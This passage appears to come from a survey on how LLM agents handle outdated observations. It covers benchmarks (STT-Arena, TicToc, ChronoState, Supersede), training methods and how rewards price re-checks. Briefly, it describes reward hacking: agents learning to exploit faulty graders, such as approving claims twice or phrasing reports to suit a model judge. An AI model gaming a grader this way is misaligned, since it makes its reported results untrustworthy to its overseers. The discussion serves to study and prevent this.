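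A language model generated the tasks. One agent then wrote a plan that assumed nothing would change, and another carried it out to confirm that the trigger fired on schedule, had the intended effect and made the plan fail. People reviewed the tasks that passed. Code grades the solvable tasks by checking the final state of the environment. The change makes 30 of the tasks unsolvable, and the agent has to recognize this and tell the user.

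These are the highest-scoring models from three companies and the best open one:

| Model | Easy (71 tasks) | Medium (67) | Hard (59) | Impossible (30) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.16% |

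The overall score can mislead. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 13.2 percent, slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini's 12.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to the leaders partly because it did best on the impossible tasks, although it solved far fewer hard tasks than they did.

These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Miaow-Lab's *STT-Arena* (2026), the project's code repository, listed no later models in May 2026, and nobody appears to have published scores for them since. Repeated attempts helped these models somewhat, but even when one success in eight tries was enough, the best of the three models tested this way scored below 50 percent.

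Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three common errors:

- **Stale-state execution.** The agent continues with its old plan after the change. In one run, it kept trying a route that had become blocked.
- **Misdiagnosis.** The agent sees that something went wrong but mistakes the cause. For example, it treats a new regulation as a technical fault and looks for a way around the fault.
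- **Missing verification.** The agent adapts its plan but doesn't check whether the new one meets the whole need. One agent moved supplies successfully and stopped, although there still weren't enough.

Only the first of these is a failure to use current information. An agent can notice the change immediately and still fail because it can't work out a new plan. To separate the effect of change from general difficulty, the researchers reran four models without the triggers. All four did better, and their ranking changed, so a model's score in a static environment is a poor guide to how well it copes with change.

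The changes in STT-Arena are also easier to notice than those in EnvOS. A trigger has to make the original plan fail, and the agent often learns of the change from a tool error. In the clinic and insurance tasks, using the old value produces a booking or approval that looks normal. A high score on STT-Arena would therefore be weak evidence that an agent notices silent changes. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests another kind of unannounced change, in which the hidden rules of an environment shift and the agent has to explore again to learn the new ones. Current agents also fall short on this benchmark.

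### What different measures capture

TicToc measures whether an agent re-checks when people would want it to, but an agent can match people's preferences perfectly and still use the new value wrongly.

EnvOS and ConcordBench measure whether the agent ends with the right result, which matters most to the user. *STALE* does something similar for memories by asking for advice that depends on the current fact. But an agent can reach the right result by luck, or with extra work that the result doesn't show. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), coding agents worked with an instruction file that contained an outdated test command. In an exploratory comparison, Claude Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the old command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third, but its success rate didn't change.

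Counting re-checks reveals some of this extra work, but not whether the agent checked the right thing. Nakayashiki gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, six notes from earlier work and let them check two against their sources. One note contained a warning that a discount had driven customers away and should never be used again, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. The models checked that note in only about a fifth of runs, and they made the decision the current record supported in 34 of 150. When the researcher replaced one of the two checks with a check of the warning, they made that decision in 145 of 150.

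The agents made two checks per run in both cases, so they would have scored the same on a simple count of checks. In a related test, adding the date of the latest source record to each note did little to change which notes the models checked. Telling the models to prefer notes that state a limit on an action they were considering raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points.

A re-check can be worthwhile even if it finds no change. If a price has a 10 percent chance of having changed and a mistake would be expensive, the agent should re-check it, even though nine out of ten such re-checks will find nothing. Song and Cai report a *useful-probe rate* for their agents, and an operator could define a similar rate as the share of re-checks that correct a wrong belief, but a low rate would not prove that the agent re-checks too often. A tester who controls how often facts change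 can instead apply the earlier rule, that a re-check is worthwhile when p × L > c, and count only the re-checks that fail it as needless.

Rates also need a clear denominator. *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* (2026) measures how often an agent that has changed a design runs a new simulation before changing it again. It counts only runs in which the agent made a real change, because in the others the agent had nothing to verify. In one condition, the instructions told the agent to run this simulation, so that rate measured whether the agent followed instructions. A tester who wants to measure an agent's judgment should leave such instructions out.

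Re-checks can prevent an agent from finishing its work. Song and Cai give an upper limit on the chance of success when each check uses up a step:

P(success) ≤ η × (H − P) / K

H is the number of steps allowed, P is the average number of steps the agent uses for checks, and K is the number of effective actions the task needs. η is the highest chance that any one action is effective. Suppose an agent has 20 steps, needs 10 effective actions, and each action has at most a 70 percent chance of being effective. If the agent uses an average of 8 steps for checks, its chance of success can't exceed 84 percent, and if it uses 12, its chance can't exceed 56 percent, unless the checks make its other actions more effective.

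When there is no fixed limit on steps, money and time measure the same trade-off. Miaow-Lab's repository lists average tool calls beside accuracy for two versions of STT-Agent, the model trained on these tasks. The first scored 23.1 percent with 32.7 calls per task, while the second scored 25.1 percent with only 15.3.

### A small scorecard

Some tests report several kinds of error separately. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes PM-Bench, in which an agent must carry out a week of planned tasks at the right moments while messages reschedule or cancel some of them. The benchmark counts tasks the agent missed, actions it took when they weren't due, and actions based on a plan that had since changed. A test of re-checking could similarly count actions based on outdated observations separately from unnecessary checks.

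Suppose a tester gives three agents the same 200 orders. In 100 orders, the stock figure is four hours old when the agent has to decide, and in 40 of those the stock has fallen too low. In the other 100, the figure is ten seconds old and nothing relevant has changed. A re-check costs $0.50 in model calls and delay, and promising pumps that aren't there costs $100. The first agent never re-checks, the second reads the stock ten times for every order, and the third usually re-checks only old figures. The results are invented:

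| Measure | Never re-checks | Constantly re-checks | Re-checks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong promises, out of 200 orders | 40 (20%) | 1 (0.5%) | 2 (1%) |
| Wrong promises, out of 40 orders where stock had fallen | 40 (100%) | 1 (2.5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Orders with an old figure that the agent re-checked | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Orders with a recent figure that the agent re-checked | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
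| Re-checks per order | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Cost of re-checks and wrong promises, per order | $20.00 | $5.50 | $1.25 |

The constant re-checker made the fewest wrong promises, but it needed 2,000 re-checks and cost more than four times as much per order as the selective agent. The problem is clear in the row for recent figures, where the agent re-checked the number every time, even though it had read it ten seconds earlier.

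A single score for agreement with people would also hide differences in cost. If people want a re-check after four hours but not after ten seconds, the selective agent's normalized alignment rate is 96 percent. The other two agents both score 50 percent, although one costs almost four times as much as the other.

The ranking by cost depends on how much a wrong promise costs. At more than $950 each, the constant re-checker would be cheaper than the selective agent on these results. The tester should publish the counts along with the total so that an operator with different costs can recalculate it. Readers can also see from the counts that the difference in errors, one wrong promise against two, could easily be chance. Even an agent with no wrong promises in the 40 orders where stock had fallen could have a true error rate of up to about 7 percent.

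## Training agents to take age into account

If an agent ignores the age of its observations, its developer can start by prompting it to take age into account. *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025), an early version of the TicToc paper, tested this on 12 models. A general reminder, "Note that the environment may be dynamic. Be aware of the time elapsed", made almost no difference.

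They then added detailed rules with examples. One example described an agent that reports snow conditions at a ski resort. It should repeat the call if it last checked the snow hours ago, but not if it checked a few minutes ago. These rules clearly helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, but did little for most of the others. In the final version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues again conclude that prompting has limited effect on most models.

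The examples show how quickly two kinds of fact change, and the model has to infer from them how quickly facts about auctions, patents and hotel rooms change. An operator that knows its tools could set an age limit for each tool's results in the prompt or, more reliably, in code.

### Learning from people's choices

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they didn't. In TicToc, the pair is a tool call and a direct answer. Training makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, measured against a frozen copy of the original model:

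gap = β × [ln(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − ln(P(other) / P₀(other))]

loss = −ln σ(gap − δ)

P is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and P₀ is the probability from the frozen copy. β is a constant (0.05 or 0.1 here), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Standard DPO has no δ. Cheng and colleagues added it as a *margin*, which makes the model separate the two responses more widely when people agreed more strongly:

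δ = |S − 1.5|

S is the average human score, where 0 means a direct answer and 3 means a tool call. A unanimous choice has a margin of 1.5, while a near tie with a score of 1.4 has a margin of 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues' formula gives near ties more influence on training than the very small amount they expected. At the start of training, when the gap is zero, the unanimous case influences the model only about 1.6 times as much as the near tie. The margin matters much less if the training set contains only samples that pass TicToc's filter for clear preferences, because their margins are all between 1 and 1.5.

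The researchers trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. The models agreed with people more often after training, but the paper shows the scores only in a bar chart, without exact figures.

Splitting the data by scenario prevents a model from succeeding by memorizing a scenario, but some test scenarios closely resemble training ones. For example, the models trained on taxi dispatch and cryptocurrency prices, and the test included ride-hailing dispatch and the stock market. The gaps before the last question also came from the same few ranges in both sets. The improvement is therefore good evidence of transfer to similar services, but weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar ones.

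### Learning from edited runs

TicToc's training covers only the choice between calling a tool and answering. Hui and colleagues trained an agent for what comes next, when a change has ruined its plan. They generated new tasks in the same way as STT-Arena's and collected 2,212 runs, which even when successful often contained blind retries or stopped without a final check. A language model edited the runs in three passes:

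1. After a change, it favored steps that find the cause over steps that repeat the failed action.
2. It made the agent read the current state before continuing.
3. It made the agent confirm that the result met every requirement before stopping.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to imitate the edited runs. They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. On solvable tasks, the reward was the share of required conditions that the final state met. On impossible tasks, a language model judged whether the agent had recognized the problem and told the user.

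The table combines STT-Arena's three levels of solvable task:

| Model | Solvable tasks (197) | Impossible tasks (30) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.57% |
| Trained on unedited runs | 19.5% | 47.0% | 23.10% |
| Trained on edited runs | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.11% |
| Edited runs, then reinforcement learning (STT-Agent-4B) | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.17% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.2% | 41.1% | 27.31% |
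| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.8% | 52.2% | 35.39% |

Editing the runs more than halved the number of tool calls but barely changed success on solvable tasks. Nearly all of its two-point gain came from impossible tasks. Reinforcement learning added another two points, which is not much more than the variation between runs.

STT-Agent-4B solves fewer of the solvable tasks than GLM-5.1 but roughly matches it overall because it is better at recognizing impossible ones. According to the paper's abstract, the agent outperforms frontier models. In the results, however, it beats six of the nine large open models, which is still impressive for its size, but none of the five closed ones.

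The score on impossible tasks deserves some caution because the same large Qwen model generated the training data and judged these tasks. The agent may have learned to report a problem in the style that this judge accepts. A different judge, or a sample of human judgments, would help show whether it did.

### Giving a model the elapsed time

ChronoState, by Siavoshian and colleagues, tests whether a model can combine elapsed time with a written rule. The prompt might describe a cached result that stays valid for an hour. The model then chooses from four actions, such as reusing the result or refreshing it, and the right choice depends on how many seconds have passed.

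The researchers fed the elapsed time directly into the model's internal computation instead of putting it in the prompt. Software converts the time into 31 numbers, which small trained components use to scale and shift the model's internal values. The original weights of the model, Qwen2.5-3B, stay frozen, and the added components make up 0.3 percent of all the parameters.

| Model | Elapsed time supplied | Correct choices |
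|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 37.3% |
| Original | In the prompt | 37.4% |
| With light training | None | 55.1% |
| With light training | Through the hidden channel | 93.1% |
| With light training | In the prompt | 98.9% |

The original model gained nothing from a timestamp, but after light training it used one almost perfectly. An ordinary timestamp also worked better than the hidden channel, so most developers have little reason to build the channel. The channel's main advantage is that software can control the time separately from text that a user or attacker might alter.

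It also makes the model dependent on that clock. When the researchers supplied the elapsed time from a different example, accuracy fell to 33 percent. When the wrong time pointed to a different available action, the model chose that action about nine times out of ten. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend that a deployed system detect disagreements between clocks instead of silently following one.

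The hidden-channel model scored 94 percent on new wordings and 84 percent on new durations. It scored only 51 percent on a family of tasks about usage quotas, which had appeared in training only in combination with other rules.

The quota rule is almost identical to one the model had already learned for background jobs. The model should wait until a job's expected time has passed, or until a quota resets, and then retrieve the result. It scored 95 percent on jobs but often kept waiting after a quota had reset. It had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of task, not to compare elapsed time with a limit in general.

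A program can make that comparison in one line:

```python
if elapsed_seconds >= lifetime_seconds:
    refresh()
```

Siavoshian and colleagues themselves prefer code like this for simple expiry rules, and it also works for quotas without any training of the agent. Developers can reserve training for judgments that have no fixed rule, such as whether a news report suggests that a shop's opening hours have changed.

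### Learning to replace old notes

Agents also have to judge when to replace an old note. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) presents a reinforcement-learning environment for this judgment. The agent reads a series of conversations one at a time and rewrites a short set of notes after each. It then uses only the notes to answer a question about a fact that changed.

The problem persisted with more capable models and longer notes. GPT-5.4 answered 92 percent of 78 questions correctly with the full conversations in context, but only 77 percent with notes of at most 300 characters. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell from 68 to 28 percent when the history grew from about two conversations to 48. It stayed at 28 percent when the notes were allowed 24 times as much space.

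Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 synthetic series of conversations, with a reward of 1 for giving the current value. The method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times, here eight, and favors the attempts that score above the group's average. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped by itself, because when all eight attempts succeed, none scores above the average and the model has nothing to learn from.

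On the 78 real questions, correct answers rose from 7 to 13 after training. This gain came from a single training run and could be partly chance. If the trained model still answered the original seven correctly, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If it got any of those seven wrong, the probability is higher.

The trained model still failed five out of six real questions, even though it answered almost all the synthetic ones correctly. The synthetic conversations stated each change plainly, while real users often implied it or used different words. Training on conversations with changes as indirect as those in *STALE* might therefore help more than further training on plainly stated changes.

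### Setting the price of a check

Supersede's reward depends on the final answer. An agent that can re-check its sources also needs a reason not to do so constantly. A simple reward subtracts the cost of checks and of errors from stale readings:

reward = value of the completed task − c × checks − L × errors from stale readings

Here c and L mean the same as in the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when p × L > c. Their ratio determines what the agent learns.

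Suppose half of the wholesaler's orders involve an old stock figure that has a 40 percent chance of being stale. The other half involve a recent figure with a 1 percent chance. Each stale figure leads to a wrong promise unless the agent checks, and a wrong promise costs 1 point. The table gives the average number of points lost per order:

| Price of a check | Never checks | Checks only old figures | Always checks | Best policy |
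|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.0055 | 0.001 | Always check |
| 0.02 | 0.205 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Check old figures |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.255 | 0.5 | Never check |

If the right penalty for a check is 0.02, an agent will learn to check constantly at a penalty of 0.001 and never to check at 0.5. The penalty doesn't have to be exact, because checking only old figures is best at any penalty between 0.01 and 0.4. If old and recent figures had more similar chances of being stale, the designer would have to set the penalty more precisely.

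Even with the right penalty for each check, an agent can learn the wrong habit if changes are too common in training. Suppose the designer makes 30 percent of recent figures stale to give the agent more practice. With a penalty of 0.02, the agent should check every recent figure, and it may continue to do so after deployment, when only 1 percent are stale. Designers therefore need to mix tasks like STT-Arena's, each of which contains a disruption, with tasks in which nothing relevant changes.

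A designer who controls the chance of change can also reward the agent's decision instead of its outcome. The reward for each check would be p × L − c, which is +0.38 for an old figure and −0.01 for a recent one. It would not depend on whether the stock happened to change.

### The prices in published rewards

Researchers have designed rewards for related problems, and these rewards penalize checking, even when nobody chose the size of the penalty for that purpose. *StateAlign* (2026) trains agents to ask for or look up missing information before they act. An agent that acts without information it needs gets nothing, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.8. Looking something up first therefore earns 0.8, while acting immediately earns 1 if the lookup was unnecessary and 0 if it was needed. Under this reward, an agent should look first only if the chance that it needs the information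 is above 20 percent, or somewhat higher with the further penalty for extra calls. That threshold may suit a routine request, but it is far too high for a large payment.

*IACM-RL* (2026) trains agents to deal with users who change their minds, and it deducts 0.5 points for each redundant call. It also scores the share of calls that match the reference answer. In a task with four required calls, a fifth call lowers that share from 100 to 80 percent, which removes another 0.5 points. Completing the whole chain of calls adds 4 points. If a stale reading would put only those 4 points at risk, a re-check that the reference answer doesn't include would lose 1 point and be worthwhile only above a 25 percent chance of staleness.

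*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes an agent whenever it receives an observation it has already seen. This discourages actions that keep producing the same error message. The paper justifies the penalty by assuming that failed actions leave the environment unchanged, so the agent loses no information by avoiding them. But if the wholesaler's agent re-checks the stock and reads 142 again, it would be penalized even though it is useful to know that the stock is still 142. Adding a retrieval time to the output would cause the opposite problem, because every reading would count as new and the agent could re-check without penalty.

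*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a controller that, in some of the agent's practice runs, monitors how useful the retrieved information is. The agent loses reward if it makes a malformed call or ignores the controller's instructions. A designer could give such a controller each tool's age limits, so the agent practices following a rule that code has calculated.

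### When the grader is wrong

All of these rewards depend on a grader. In a test, a grading error distorts a score, but in training it also changes the agent's behavior. Suppose a pass-or-fail grader accepts a fraction f of wrong promises and rejects a fraction r of correct ones. The average penalty for a wrong promise then shrinks:

effective L = L × (1 − f − r)

If f is 30 percent and r is 10 percent, a penalty of 1 becomes 0.6. If each check subtracts 0.02 from the reward, the agent should check when the chance of staleness is above 3.3 percent instead of 2 percent. Random errors of this size make the agent check a little less often and learn more slowly.

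Consistent grading errors do more damage. If the grader compares each promise with the stock at the start of the task, it accepts every promise based on the old figure, and the agent learns that re-checking is pointless. EnvOS's audit found that its grader had once accepted a duplicate approval. An agent trained with that grader might have learned to approve every claim twice, since the grader would not have penalized it.

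Supersede's grader compares text to check whether an answer contains the current value. GPT-4.1 mini scored 57.7 percent with this grader and 63 percent with a language-model judge, so the text comparison probably rejects some correct answers. It might also accept some bad ones. If a user has moved from Detroit to the suburbs, a grader that checks only for the new value could accept "Detroit or the suburbs".

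Patel provides an optional penalty for stating an outdated value, though the reported training run didn't use it. The penalty could wrongly punish a correct answer such as "She moved from Detroit to the suburbs", which mentions both the old and new places. Designers can test the grader on such answers before training and read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts during training.

### Unfamiliar rates of change

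An agent can also learn an age limit that suits only its training environment. In the earlier example of a fact that changes every 10 hours on average, the best age limit was 12 minutes when a mistake cost 50 times as much as a check. An agent trained on prices like that may learn the number without learning what it depends on. The table shows what happens if it then uses the same limit for other prices:

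| Average time between changes | Best age limit | Chance that a 12-minute-old price is stale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 minutes | 18% |
| 10 hours | 12 minutes | 2% |
| 30 days | 14.5 hours | 0.03% |

The agent accepts nine times the risk it should with the hourly price, and may re-check about 70 times as often as necessary with the monthly price. A fixed schedule showed the same weakness in ERRAND's tests.

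Training on a range of rates of change helps only if each task contains some evidence of the rate, such as a version history or a publication schedule. Without that evidence, the agent can only learn one compromise for all the rates. TicToc provides little practice in inferring the rate from evidence, because each scenario has a fixed level of time sensitivity. A model can learn that auctions change quickly and patents slowly, but it gets no practice with an auction house that updates its prices once a day.

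A designer could test for this by training an agent on prices that change hourly or monthly, then running it on prices that change every ten minutes or every week. The wording of the tasks should stay the same, so that only the version history reveals the difference. If the agent has learned the general rule, it will re-check the faster-changing prices sooner. ChronoState's quota result suggests a separate test with familiar rates of change and unfamiliar wording.

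The software can also keep the estimated change rates in a table and show the agent the relevant one with each reading. Training then only has to teach the agent to use the rates, not memorize them. If a supplier starts changing its prices hourly, the operator can update one number in the table, whereas updating a rate the model learned in training would require retraining it.
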